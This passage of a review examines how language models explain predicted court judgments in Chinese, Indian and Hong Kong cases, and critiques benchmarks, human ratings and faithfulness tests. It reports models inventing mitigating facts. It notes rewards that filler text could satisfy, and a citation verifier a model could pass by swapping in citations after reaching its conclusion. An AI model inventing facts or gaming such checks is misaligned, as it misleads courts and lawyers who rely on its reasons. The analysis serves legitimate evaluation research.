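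| Charge, macro-F1 | 79.9 | 93.1 |
| Prison term within 25 per cent | 33.2 | 49.0 |
| Article of law, micro-F1 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

This is much better evidence of faithfulness than was possible with Ye's model, because changing the text changed the prediction. However, the reasons do not explain the predicted article of law, because the system predicts it from the facts alone.

In one fraud case, the defendant had taken 166,000 yuan from a victim by promising to get the victim's relatives a lighter punishment. The generated reasons mentioned his confession but not that he had given himself up. The system predicted 42 months in prison, while the court had imposed 36. Given the court's reasons instead, it predicted 36.

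The high scores for the charge are less impressive than they look, because a court writes its reasons to support the charge, and those reasons may reveal it. The reasons in the paper's robbery example describe how the defendant "forcibly robbed" the victim. Those in the fraud example end by naming the crime, although Wu and colleagues' extraction rule should have cut the text off before that point. If the reasons in many training cases named the crime, the second model could have learned just to repeat the name.

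Wu and colleagues only replaced the generated reasons with better ones. Substituting false reasons would be more revealing. For example, the system could be given reasons stating that Qian intended to kill, alongside facts that describe a minor injury. If it then predicted homicide, that would confirm that the reasons drive the prediction, but it would also mean that the system relies too little on the facts to correct an error in the reasons.

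The explanation also starts only with the finished reasons, so it does not cover how the generator wrote them. The fraud case shows that leaving out the surrender probably lengthened the predicted sentence, but not why the generator left it out. Jain and colleagues faced the same limit with their extractor. Researchers have since used rewards to train models to write such reasons in four steps, which makes the order of the reasons clearer but does not by itself remove this limit.

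### Newer models and benchmarks

Hou and Zeng (2025) trained ShiZhi, a small language model, on more than 110,000 cases to write the whole court view, including the charge. It has a ROUGE-1 of 70.0 and a charge accuracy of 86.5 per cent. The charge counts as correct if the name of the actual charge appears anywhere in the text. If the actual charge was intentional injury, a court view that convicted Qian of homicide and explicitly rejected intentional injury would still count as correct.

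The paper also reports a macro-F1 of 92.75 for charges, which seems to be a second and better result. In fact it is the accuracy in another form:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8648}{1 + 0.8648} = 0.9275$$

This is the F1 score that results if a wrong charge never counts as a false positive. Hou and Zeng conclude that their model can write "legally coherent and factually grounded court views", but none of their measures compares the text with the facts.

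*JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at the legal content. In its benchmark, a model writes a complete criminal judgment from the facts, and the charges, prison term, fine and cited articles are then extracted and compared with the real ones. Many of the 501 test cases involve more than one charge. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, trained on the task and given similar cases and possibly relevant articles, had an F1 of 96 for charges and 77 for articles. Its average score for prison terms was 0.68, equivalent to the score for predicting 25 months when the court imposed 17.

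JuDGE scores the reasoning by its similarity to the court's. One of its two measures, BERTScore, compares word vectors instead of exact words, so it can recognise a paraphrase. But even a weak system can get a fairly high BERTScore. LexiLaw, a language model for law, wrote judgments after seeing a few samples. Its F1 was 41 for charges and less than 1 for articles, yet its reasoning had a BERTScore of 0.72, compared with 0.86 for the best system. Su and colleagues found that the legal models often copied from the samples and ignored the facts of the new case.

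In *JUSTICE* (2026), one language model forms an intermediate conclusion about the case and another writes the final document. Much like Ye's model, the second model starts from a conclusion it did not reach itself. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,462 criminal, civil and administrative judgments. It uses 13 measures because word overlap can miss a wrong charge or a missing payment.

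One of these measures compares the justifications directly. A language model lists the main points of reasoning in the generated judgment and in the real one. An evaluator model then labels how well each generated point matches each real one, and a fixed formula turns the labels into a score for agreement with the court. This should catch the difference between "intentionally" and "negligently", which barely changes a ROUGE score, if the evaluator model detects it.

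ShiZhi, JuDGE and ChJGBench compare finished texts with the court's, so none tests faithfulness. Hou and colleagues also compare charges predicted after writing a court view with charges predicted directly. This can show whether writing the view first improves predictions on average, but not whether a particular view led to a particular charge. A more direct test would be easy to run on a model like ShiZhi, which writes its reasons before it names the charge. A researcher could stop the model just before it names the charge, change "intentionally" to "negligently" in its reasons, and let it continue. If it still wrote "intentional injury", the word "intentionally" in its reasons did not determine the charge.

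## Indian appeals: written explanations rated by lawyers

Comparing an explanation with the court's wording can miss a wrong charge, so researchers working on Indian appeals have also asked lawyers to grade the explanations their programs write. In this task, which has changed little since 2021, a program reads the text of an appeal, predicts whether the appellant wins and gives a reason. The form of the reason has changed from marked sentences to free text and then to a template based on IRAC.

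### Fifty-six cases marked by five experts

*ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task of predicting and explaining court judgments, with about 35,000 Indian Supreme Court cases. For 56 of them, five legal experts marked the sentences that explained the outcome and ranked them by importance.

The best model predicted 78 per cent of outcomes correctly, and the experts 94 per cent. If each expert was wrong about 6 per cent of the time, any two must have agreed on the outcome in at least 88 per cent of cases. They could still have marked different sentences, as the two Strasbourg specialists did.

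To explain a prediction, Malik and colleagues hid parts of the text and measured how the model's output changed, first for large blocks and then for single sentences. They found that the resulting explanations differed significantly from the experts'. As with the Strasbourg highlights, the mismatch could come from either the predictor or the explanation method. But they did at least test the predictor itself, which the later Indian studies of written explanations did not do.

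The models did best when they read only the last 512 tokens of a judgment, which is usually where the court explains and announces its decision. The dataset was supposed to leave out the decision, but *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) reports that some decisions remained in the text. It also found that replacing "co." with "company" had turned "concerned" into "companycerned".

### Free text that turns out to be copied

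Nigam, Sharma and colleagues (2024) released PredEx in *Legal Judgment Reimagined*. It is a set of 15,222 judgments from the Supreme Court and the high courts, each with an explanation. Ten law students made the explanations by extracting the passages that were pivotal to the judge's reasoning, and were told not to add their own interpretation.

Nigam and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, to output a decision followed by an explanation, using 12,178 of the cases. The model could process only a limited amount of text, so they gave it the last 1,000 words of each judgment.

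A senior legal expert, also one of the paper's authors, rated the explanations for 50 test cases from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the explanation was partly accurate but missed critical details, a 4 meant it was comparable to the reference explanation, and a 5 meant it was completely accurate and possibly better than the reference.

*NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama*, by much the same team, added a collection of 702,945 judgments and a new model. INLegalLlama is Llama-2 trained first on about 138,000 case texts and then on PredEx. The table compares it with other models on PredEx. Aalap is a model trained on various Indian legal tasks. The ratings cover the same 50 cases for every model. Half of the appeals in the full test set succeeded, so guessing would get 50 per cent of outcomes right.

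| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Rating (1 to 5) | Correct outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 31.0 | 63.3 | 2.24 | 50.8 |
| Aalap | 27.1 | 55.4 | 2.46 | – |
| Llama-2 | 32.1 | 61.9 | 3.06 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2, trained on PredEx | 49.7 | 69.1 | 2.84 | 52.2 |
| Llama-2, trained on case texts | 33.6 | 58.3 | 3.26 | 50.9 |
| INLegalLlama | 50.8 | 68.3 | 3.54 | 76.1 |

Training on PredEx raised Llama-2's word overlap by more than half and gave it the best BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, but its rating from lawyers fell. The version trained only on case texts has the second-lowest BERTScore and the second-highest rating. These figures give a correlation with the lawyers' ratings of 0.57 for ROUGE-1 and 0.33 for BERTScore, though six models are too few to estimate either precisely.

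One published example suggests why overlap rose so much. Central Bank of India had lent money to a sugar company and held its sugar as security. The High Court ordered part of the proceeds from selling the sugar to go to cane growers and workers, and the bank appealed. Llama-2 trained on PredEx correctly predicted that the appeal would succeed. Its explanation repeats two paragraphs of the Supreme Court's judgment almost word for word, including the paragraph numbers 18 and 19. The reference explanation consists of the same two paragraphs, so the overlap is nearly perfect.

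Nigam and colleagues present this example as evidence that training reduces invented content. That is fair, since a copied paragraph comes from the file and agrees with the court. But the model could copy these paragraphs only because the court had already written them, and in them the court says that the High Court was in error. The output is effectively an extractive rationale, with no test of whether the extract influenced the prediction.

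The untrained Llama-2 did worse on the same appeal. It predicted that the bank would lose, then explained that the High Court's order would be reversed and the bank's rights upheld. It also cited paragraphs for things they did not contain. Other models produced stranger results:

- Zephyr, another open model, answered both that a tax appeal was likely to succeed and that it was not, with almost the same explanation each time.
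- Gemini Pro gave one decision in Chinese.
- In a labour dispute, the Llama-2 trained on case texts gave no clear decision and wrote "The order is upheld" over and over, numbering each repetition.

The PredEx ratings may understate these problems, because Nigam and colleagues removed repeated decisions and explanations from the output and excluded cases where a model produced no result.

The ratings also depend little on how well a model predicts outcomes. The Llama-2 model trained on case texts did no better than chance across the test set, yet lawyers gave 46 of its 50 explanations a 3 or a 4. An explanation can discuss the right statute and dispute while supporting the wrong outcome, and the scale gives credit for partial accuracy.

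Nigam and colleagues write that their trained model's explanations even surpass those of legal professionals, and cite its ratings of 4. But a 4 on their scale means comparable, and only one of the model's 50 PredEx explanations received a 5.

The ratings for 54 of the cases that the ILDC experts had marked also contain an error. The main results give an average of 3.65 for the untrained Llama-2 and 3.30 for the version trained on PredEx, but the counts of individual ratings give 3.30 for the untrained model and 3.65 for the trained one. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* repeats both the averages and the counts. If the counts are right, INLegalLlama's ratings add up to 198 points, one more than the total for the version trained on PredEx.

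INLegalLlama's predictions are much better than those of the other models in the table. The F1 of about 90 per cent in the paper's abstract belongs to classifiers that write no explanation. INLegalLlama got 76 per cent of the PredEx cases right when it was trained to predict and explain, but only 52 per cent when it was trained just to predict. Its developers suggest that writing an explanation helps the model reason towards the decision. But in the examples they publish, the model gives its decision before the explanation. Training on explanations may have taught it which passages matter, but that would not make any particular explanation faithful.

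### From a judgment to an IRAC-style form

*Vichara* replaces the single prompt with six stages. It trains a classifier for the first and prompts a general language model for the rest:

1. The classifier gives every sentence one of seven roles: fact, lower court's ruling, argument, statute, precedent, reason for the decision, or ruling by the present court.
2. From the fact sentences, the language model extracts the case context: the parties, the issue, what each side wants and which court is hearing the appeal.
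3. The model goes through the document in segments and lists the decision points. Each is a single legal determination with its issue, decision-maker and outcome, plus the reasoning and date if the text gives them.
4. The program keeps only the decision points of the present court and adds the last sentence labelled as that court's ruling. From these and the case context, the model writes a summary of what the court decided.
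5. The model compares the summary with what the appellant wanted and predicts whether the appeal succeeded.
6. Given the outcome and the earlier extracts, the model writes an explanation with five headings: facts, legal issues, applicable law and precedents, analysis, and predicted conclusion.

Stages 3 and 4 look for the court's own reasoning and ruling, so the system reports a decision rather than predicting one. In the worked example, the Supreme Court had ruled in 1969 that the State could not charge sales tax on standing trees. The State asked for a review because a retrospective amendment had extended the tax to timber that the seller agreed to cut. The input includes the court's conclusion that the timber counted as goods. The system summarises this as what the court "ruled", then writes in its explanation that the court "is expected to rule" the same thing.

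India has more than 51 million pending cases, and the developers hope that such predictions will help courts prioritise appeals. But this system needs the judges' reasoning, which does not exist until they have worked through the appeal. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) comes closer to a forecast. It uses the same kind of classifier to select the facts, statutes and precedents from the judgment and gives a model only those parts, although the court still wrote the facts after hearing the case.

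The timber example also contains two mistakes that don't show in the finished explanation. The case context names "the Court" as the respondent. One decision point records that the court dismissed the appeal, which was the 1969 result the State wanted to overturn. Stage 4 filters out lower courts' decisions but cannot remove an earlier decision by the same court.

With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the system correctly predicted 81.6 per cent of the 3,044 PredEx test cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for INLegalLlama. On the 56 cases that the ILDC experts had marked, the system was 80.4 per cent accurate and the experts were 94 per cent accurate. The system searches the text for the ruling, so its score is modest.

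The results on the 56 cases call for caution. The developers tried four language models, which got 45, 44, 43 and 42 cases right, so only three cases separate the best from the worst. *Vichara* reports a standard deviation of 0.37 points for GPT-4o mini's accuracy over five runs. That is too low for runs on 56 cases, because one case is worth 1.8 points and any difference between the runs would give a standard deviation of at least 0.7.

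The developers also removed one stage at a time to see how much each contributed. Leaving out the decision points reduced accuracy the most, to 71.7 per cent. Without the sentence roles and the court's final sentence, accuracy was still 79.12 per cent, probably because the rest of the judgment makes the outcome clear. These figures have problems too. Five runs on 56 cases make 280 predictions, and no number of correct predictions gives 79.12 per cent (221 would give 78.93 and 222 would give 79.29). The same table lists the full system's F1 as 81.25, but in the main results 81.25 is its precision and its F1 is 80.30.

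### What three advocates rated

Three practising advocates with seven to eight years of experience rated 25 explanations from each of the four models. They received the case document, the predicted outcome and the explanation, and scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for clarity, linking and usefulness. Clarity is how readable and logically structured the explanation is. Linking is how well it connects the facts and legal reasoning to the predicted outcome. Usefulness is how much it would help a legal professional.

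| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | ROUGE-1 | Correct outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.6 | 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.8 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.7 | 71.7 |

The last two columns are for PredEx. Qwen has the highest word overlap and the lowest rating for linking. Mistral has the lowest accuracy of the four, but the advocates preferred its explanations to those of the other two open models.

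The advocates agreed well, with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.70 depending on the scale. The two Strasbourg specialists agreed much less, but they were selecting the important words in a file, while the advocates were grading finished texts. The four models the advocates graded also differed visibly in quality, which makes agreement easier.

GPT-4o mini's average of 4.96 out of 5 for linking means that at most three of the 75 marks, from three advocates rating 25 explanations each, were below 5. If the 25 cases were a random sample, the model would have predicted about five of them wrongly, and the advocates must have given top marks to explanations of outcomes that the court had rejected. This is possible because linking is defined only as whether the explanation supports the predicted outcome. A lawyer therefore cannot rely on a high linking score to rule out a well-argued but wrong prediction.

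The usefulness scale has a different problem, which is that it is defined in two ways. The main text of *Vichara* defines it as help in understanding the court's reasoning, but the instructions to the advocates refer to "the reasoning behind the AI's decision". The advocates could compare an explanation with the judgment, but they received nothing that would have let them check how the program had reached its prediction.

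The PredEx scale compares an explanation with extracts from the judgment, so it mostly measures agreement with the court. The ratings for clarity and linking measure plausibility. None of these ratings measures faithfulness. An explanation that the model guessed from the name of the lower court would get poor marks on all of them, even if it were true.

Stage 5 predicts the outcome by comparing the summary of the ruling with what the appellant wanted, so a faithful explanation for the timber case would be roughly "the court's ruling gave the State what it asked for". Stage 6 instead describes how the tax statutes apply to the facts, a step that the prediction in stage 5 did not require. Like Ye's model for Chinese court views, stage 6 receives an outcome and writes reasons for it.

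The summary from stage 4 is therefore a better guide to the prediction than the polished explanation. Someone could test this by changing the summary to say the court had refused the tax and checking whether the prediction changes. A second test, like Ye's with false charges, could give stage 6 the opposite outcome and ask the advocates to rate the resulting explanation. If the linking score stayed near 5, it would reflect the model's ability to justify any outcome.

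The ratings also can't show that the IRAC-style headings help, because the advocates never rated free text from the same models and every version with a stage removed kept the headings. GPT-4o mini may just write better than the other three.

### Looking up the precedents

A program can check without a lawyer whether the precedents cited in an explanation exist. *Falkor-IRAC* does this for answers to legal questions, and the same check could be applied to explanations of predicted appeal outcomes. For the paper, Joy Bose, an independent researcher, used a language model to extract the issues, rules, conclusions and citations from Indian judgments and stored them as a graph. Its nodes include cases and statutes, and its links record relations such as one case overruling another.

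A language model drafts an answer with citations, and a separate program, the verifier, looks up the citations in the graph. The verifier returns one of four results: valid, invalid (a cited case is missing or overruled), conflict (two cited cases disagree and no higher ruling has settled the point) or stale (a cited statute has been repealed). If the answer is invalid or stale, the model may revise it up to twice. If it still fails, the system declines to answer.

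The paper defines validity strictly. A claim $c$ has the form "this conclusion follows from this rule, applied to these facts, under this precedent", and

$$\text{Valid}(c) = 1 \iff \text{the graph contains a path } P_c \text{ such that } P_c \models c$$

where $P_c \models c$ means that the path supports every element of the claim. The checks that the verifier runs are much weaker. In the worked example, a person whose bail application failed in the Sessions Court asks whether they can apply again. The answer is yes, before the High Court, if there are fresh grounds or changed circumstances, and it cites a Supreme Court decision from 2004. The verifier confirms that this decision is in the graph, that no later case in the graph overruled it and that the cited section of the criminal procedure code is in force. It then returns "valid" with a confidence of 1.0.

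None of those queries compares the decision with the answer. If the model had written that nobody may ever apply for bail twice and cited the same decision and section, the result would have been the same. Bose acknowledges that "valid" does not mean legally correct. The result also depends heavily on keeping the graph up to date. The example lists the section as in force, but India replaced that code in July 2024.

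The experiments were very small. Bose ran ten questions against a graph of 51 judgments on an ordinary computer. Seven timed out, and one of the other three produced an answer with citations. The verifier found both citations in the graph. In a separate test, the verifier recognised eight real case names from the graph and rejected two invented ones. This confirms that the lookup works, but checking the names against a simple list would have given the same result.

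A harder test would use real cases that are missing from the graph. The verifier would reject them with the note "Possible hallucination". This would happen constantly, because the graph contains only 51 judgments and ILDC alone contains almost 700 times as many. A larger graph would reduce these false alarms, but it would not help detect real precedents that do not support the claim, which are harder for a reader to notice than invented ones.

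The check therefore extends factual grounding from the case file to the law, but it covers only the existence and status of each authority. It provides no evidence of faithfulness, and the revision step may make unfaithful citations more likely. When the verifier rejects an answer, the model can keep its conclusion and replace the citation with one that passes. The reader then sees a real precedent that the model found after reaching its conclusion. Testing whether a precedent influenced the answer would require changing the precedent and seeing whether the answer changes.

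## Four-step reasoning trained by reward in Chinese criminal cases

*Vichara* predicts the outcome of an appeal before it writes its explanation. *JPO* reverses this order for Chinese criminal cases. Its method, Juris Policy Optimization, trains a language model to extract the facts, find the article of law, determine the charge and work out the sentence before giving its answer. This order allows the steps to affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that they do.

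### A syllogism in the prompt

The simplest way to get such steps is to ask the model for them. In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) gave a version of GPT-3 a prompt explaining that the major premise of a legal syllogism is the law, the minor premise is the facts and the conclusion is the judgment, and asked it to decide cases this way. In one case, a man kicked another to the ground and took his phone by coercion. Without the syllogism, the model answered theft and assault, even when prompted to think step by step. When given the syllogism, it stated the law on robbery, applied it to both acts and correctly answered robbery.

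On 800 cases covering eight common charges, the model named the right charge 68.5 per cent of the time with the syllogism prompt, 64.5 per cent with no special instruction, and 58.75 per cent when told to think step by step. Jiang and Yang had picked charges that the model already handled fairly well. On a much larger test set, the model was right only about 30 per cent of the time with no special instruction, mostly because it used inaccurate names for the charges.

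The stated law could be wrong even when the conclusion was right. In another robbery case, the model cited Article 266, which covers fraud, instead of Article 263. It still described the article as covering robbery, so it may have applied the right rule under the wrong number.

In a theft case, the model given the step-by-step prompt listed the defendant's surrender to the police and then convicted him of "theft and surrender". The syllogism left the surrender out. This omission works for predicting the charge, but a surrender can shorten a sentence, so a model that also predicts sentences needs a further step.

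### Rationales written from the judgment

The usual datasets of Chinese judgments contain many charges and sentences but no step-by-step reasoning. Juris Policy Optimization therefore used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write some. The model received the case and the court's judgment, with a prompt asking for a process "explaining how to deduce the judgment result" in four steps. In the last step, it had to give the range of sentences the law allows, choose a baseline and adjust it for the circumstances. Smaller models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then learned from about 240,000 cases to produce these rationales and the court's decision from the facts alone.

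The teacher was given the charge and the sentence, so it never had to work them out. Ye's model was similarly given a charge, and it wrote reasons for whatever charge it received, including false ones. In early experiments, an unconstrained teacher stated the answer first and then justified it. The four-step prompt makes the text move from the facts to the sentence, but the teacher is still given the sentence before it writes. *JPO* acknowledges that these rationales may be after-the-fact justifications.

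### What the reward measures

In the second stage, the model writes its own responses to 9,691 cases, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward is

$$R = 0.75\,R_{\text{legal}} + 0.0625\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1875\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

$R_{\text{legal}}$ combines a check of the output format with scores for the articles, charges and sentence. The article score multiplies the share of predicted articles that are correct by the share of correct articles that the model predicted. The charge score works the same way. For a predicted sentence $\hat{S}$ and a true sentence $S$, the score is

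$$R_{\text{sentence}} = \exp\left(-3\,\frac{|\hat{S}-S|}{S}\right)$$

$R_{\text{structure}}$ rewards the presence of each of the four steps, and gives more for longer steps up to a limit. $R_{\text{consistency}}$ is the average of three scores for the links between adjacent steps:

- **Facts to article:** a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature of the facts as separate evidence, estimates how probable the predicted article is.
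- **Article to charge:** a table built from the training data gives 2 points if the article directly governs the charge, 1 if it is indirectly relevant and 0 otherwise. The score is the points divided by 2.
- **Charge to sentence:** the score measures how typical the sentence is for the charge. For a single charge whose sentences have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it simplifies to $\exp\big(-(\hat{S}-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2\big)$.

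The reward doesn't depend on what the steps say. The consistency scores use only the facts the model received and its final answer, so a response with the four headings, enough filler under each and the same answer would earn the same reward. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the model that the imitation stage produced probably keeps the text looking like legal reasoning.

The last link also gives higher scores to predictions close to the average sentence for the charge. Suppose sentences for a charge average 12 months with a standard deviation of 8. If a court imposed 30 months for an unusually brutal attack, a model that predicted exactly 30 would score only 0.08 on this link. But the link has only a sixteenth of the total weight, and it seems to help in most cases. When the developers trained a 3-billion-parameter model without it, the average sentence score fell from 0.536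 to 0.497.

### A surrender missing from the facts

In one published example, two neighbours quarrelled over where to put drainage pipes for a village road. The defendant pushed his neighbour, who fell and broke his right leg. A forensic examiner classed the injury as minor. The court convicted the defendant of intentional injury under Article 234 and sentenced him to 12 months.

The model's response goes as follows:

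1. It lists the place, the people, the quarrel, the push and the injury.
2. It cites Article 234 and matches the push and the broken leg to the elements of the offence.
3. It gives the charge as intentional injury.
4. It notes that the maximum is three years and sets a baseline of about one year. It then reduces this because the defendant "voluntarily surrendered and truthfully confessed", which Article 67 treats as a ground for leniency, and predicts 10 months.

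The article and the charge are right, and the sentence score is

$$\exp\left(-3 \times \frac{|10-12|}{12}\right) = \exp\left(-3 \times \frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.61$$

But the facts printed in *JPO* include no surrender or confession. The printed version may be abridged. If it isn't, the model made up its only reason for going below the baseline.

No part of the reward would detect the invented surrender. The final answer lists only Article 234, so the use of Article 67 goes unscored. Article 234 and intentional injury match perfectly in the table. The sentencing step is present, and the surrender makes it longer. The invention did lower the score here, because the baseline was almost exactly what the court imposed. But the reward penalized the two-month error regardless of its cause. If the court had imposed 10 months, the answer would have received a perfect sentence score despite the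 same invented surrender.

This may come from the imitation stage. When the teacher model has to explain a lenient sentence and the facts contain no reason for leniency, it may invent one, and the smaller model would learn to do the same. The paper describes no check of the teacher's rationales against the facts.

The other response printed in full has a similar problem. A man struck another with the back of a sickle and later compensated him. The rationale puts the compensation at 22,000 yuan, but the printed facts give no figure. Someone shortening the case for publication might cut an exact sum, so this example makes it somewhat more likely that the printed facts were abridged. The developers' analysis of the remaining errors does not show whether the model invented such details, because none of its five categories covers invented facts.

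### Three experts and 800 cases

Three legal experts graded the content of the reasoning steps, which the reward does not measure. They reviewed responses on 800 cases from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and marked each step as satisfactory or not without being told which version had written it. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.73.

The table puts their ratings beside the automatic scores on the test set, all out of 100.

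| | Before training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, F1 | 57.3 | 87.1 | 92.8 |
| Sentence score | 21.1 | 42.2 | 55.1 |
| Fact step satisfactory | 62 | 71 | 88 |
| Statute step satisfactory | 51 | 66 | 81 |
| Charge step satisfactory | 49 | 59 | 77 |
| Sentence step satisfactory | 28 | 47 | 70 |

A model that was off by 20 per cent in every case would get a sentence score of 55.1. Imitation raised the charge score by 30 points, but raised the experts' approval of the reasoning about the charge by only 10. Nearly every case has a single charge, so the F1 is close to the share of cases in which the model gave the right charge. If the 800 cases resemble the rest of the test set, the final model gave the right charge with unsatisfactory reasoning in at least 16 per cent of cases.

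The fact step improved even though it contains no prediction and the reward does not depend on its content. One explanation is that careful extraction of the facts leads to better answers, so training on the answers also improved the extraction. That would be some evidence that the steps influence the prediction. But the reward also favours longer steps, which may have produced fuller lists of facts, and the experts may have rated a fact step more generously when the rest of the response was good.

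*JPO* also reports that the consistency scores correlate with the experts' ratings at 0.64 to 0.72, and presents this as a sign that the scores track the quality of the reasoning. But the scores ignore the text of the steps, so the correlation probably arises because both the scores and the ratings depend on the answer. A wrong charge lowers the consistency score and leads experts to reject the step that argues for it.

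### Changing one decisive fact

To test faithfulness, the developers' legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of drugs. In the neighbours' case, changing the injury from minor to serious should raise the sentence to at least three years. The model passed if its article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. It passed in 83 per cent of cases after reward training, 61 per cent after imitation alone and 43 per cent before training.

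Only one of the three outputs had to change. A model that randomly raised or lowered the sentence after every edit would pass about half the time, so the 43 per cent may reflect no legal understanding. The 83 per cent is well above that chance rate. Editing irrelevant facts as well, to check that the answer stayed the same, would have been a useful control.

The developers conclude that the written steps "drive the prediction rather than decorate it". The test can't establish this, because it involved changing the facts and checking the answer. The model could have gone straight from the facts to the answer and written steps to fit it. The Dutch tort networks could pass tests that isolated a single condition, even though they wrote no explanations.

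In a more informative experiment, they repeated the training with rationales from a teacher that was free to start from the answer. The cases, the court's answers and the reward were the same, but the pass rate on the edited cases fell to 60 per cent. The sentence score on ordinary cases fell much less, from 0.551 to 0.522. So the order of the reasoning in the training data affected how well the model responded to decisive facts. The model may rely on the steps it writes, or training on rationales that work forward to the answer may have taught it which facts matter, without the written steps affecting its answer in a particular case.

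A model can also pass one kind of edited-fact test and fail another. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that differ in one decisive condition, so that the facts establish the charge in only one of them. Models trained on these pairs were about 99 per cent accurate on new pairs. The researchers then took cases from other collections and either removed the decisive evidence or left only the accusation. The same models still found the charge established in 94 to 97 per cent of these cases. On one collection, Qwen3-8B's rate of this error rose from 63 per cent before training to 96.5 per cent afterwards.

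Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to recognise how the pairs were made. Juris Policy Optimization does not train on edited cases, so this should not affect its 83 per cent. But its example edits replace one clear fact with another and don't show what the model does when a decisive fact is missing.

Testing whether the steps matter requires changing them. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open models on seven kinds of task by inserting a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. For a model to count as faithful, its reasoning had to agree with its answer both with and without the insertion, unless it openly explained a change of direction. The insertion also had to change the reasoning or the answer. This definition is strict, since a model that points out the flaw and keeps its original answer fails.

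On law exam questions, the models were faithful in 70 per cent of cases on average, compared with 50 per cent across all tasks. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered overall faithfulness from 60 to 46 per cent in one model family and from 61 to 51 per cent in another. Juris Policy Optimization trains in the same order, and most of its reward is also for correct answers. But the decline may not extend to law. On the legal questions, the model from the first family that had both kinds of training scored 86 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for a version trained only by reinforcement learning.

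The same method would work on the neighbours' case. Someone could delete the mention of surrender from the fourth step and let the model finish. If the predicted sentence rose to 12 months, the mention had affected the prediction, and that part of the rationale would be faithful even if the surrender never happened.

### Checking the steps themselves

A reward can also depend on what the steps contain. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) adds a score for the sentencing factors that the model extracts, including the defendant's attitude to confessing, because a reward for the outcome alone gives no useful signal when the prediction is right but the reasoning is wrong. In its experiments, a language model assigns this score. The grader could catch a surrender that the model invented if it compares the factors with the case file.

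*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) checks each step while the model is still reasoning. Its system for Hong Kong cases identifies the points in dispute and works through them. A second model, the verifier, scores each step on correctness (whether it fits the facts and legal logic), progress (whether it moves towards a judgment) and potential (the share of sampled continuations from that step that reach the court's decision). The verifier learns from examples scored this way, so it does not need the court's decision to score steps in a new case.

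The system uses the lowest of the three scores and makes a correction if it is below 0.5. If the facts don't support a step, the system traces it back to the case file and revises it. A step based on an invented surrender that happened to lead to the right decision would score high on potential, but it should fail on correctness.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained without these additions, agreed with the court in 72.4 per cent of cases. The full system agreed in 80.3 per cent, which fell to 74.5 per cent without checking and correction. The verifier correctly judged 85.7 per cent of the 160 steps that people had labelled. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge every step of a five-step rationale correctly less than half the time.

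A bigger problem is that GPT-4 had expanded the descriptions of the facts in the case files, using the court's reasoning and judgment, so that they would contain enough to support the court's decision. GPT-4 and legal experts checked that the descriptions did not reveal the result, but the accuracy figures may still be a poor guide to accuracy on cases that no court has decided. GPT-4 also used the court's reasoning and decision when it scored the verifier's training examples, so the verifier partly measures agreement with the court. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the steps caused the predictions.

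Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, measure agreement more directly. Legal experts and a language model broke down 1,389 Chinese insider-trading decisions into about 43 items each, such as dates, sums and descriptions of events, following the IRAC scheme. IRAC recall is the average share of these items that also appear in a model's reasoning:

$$\text{IRAC recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i}{R_i}$$

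where $R_i$ is the number of items in the reference for case $i$ and $O_i$ the number that the model matched.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 out of 100 for logical coherence, as judged by DeepSeek-R1 itself, but its IRAC recall was 65.8. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest recall, 72.5, and a coherence score of 69.7. A rationale can therefore read well and still omit a third of what the decision relied on. Recall also does not penalise additions, so an invented surrender would not lower a model's score on this measure either.

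Yu and colleagues also tried a prompt in which experts set out the steps, from how the inside information arose to the penalty. The prompt raised GPT-4o's recall from 66.1 to 71.8 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's recall to 58.6 and its coherence score to 62.7. Legal experts who examined such cases found that the imposed order had led reasoning models to misapply provisions and fabricate analysis.

Training a model on fixed steps may work better than imposing them in a prompt. In the Juris Policy Optimization experiments, training with free-form reasoning gave a sentence score of 0.503, compared with 0.551 for the four steps. But the experiments did not measure how often the model invented facts under either scheme. A model that must always write about sentencing circumstances may invent some when the file contains none.

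## GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression: complete structure, shallow analysis

The European Court of Human Rights assesses complaints about freedom of expression in a fixed order of steps. Raina and colleagues used these steps to grade the reasoning of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026. They collected 30 judgments on Article 10 of the Convention, all published since April 2025. For each case, they gave the model the facts, the relevant national law and the application numbers of the precedents the court had cited. The model wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation.

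### A test that can end at any step

Article 10 protects the freedom to express, receive and pass on information and ideas, and lists the aims for which a state may restrict it. The court therefore asks up to four questions:

1. **Interference:** Did a public authority restrict the applicant's freedom of expression? If not, there is no violation.
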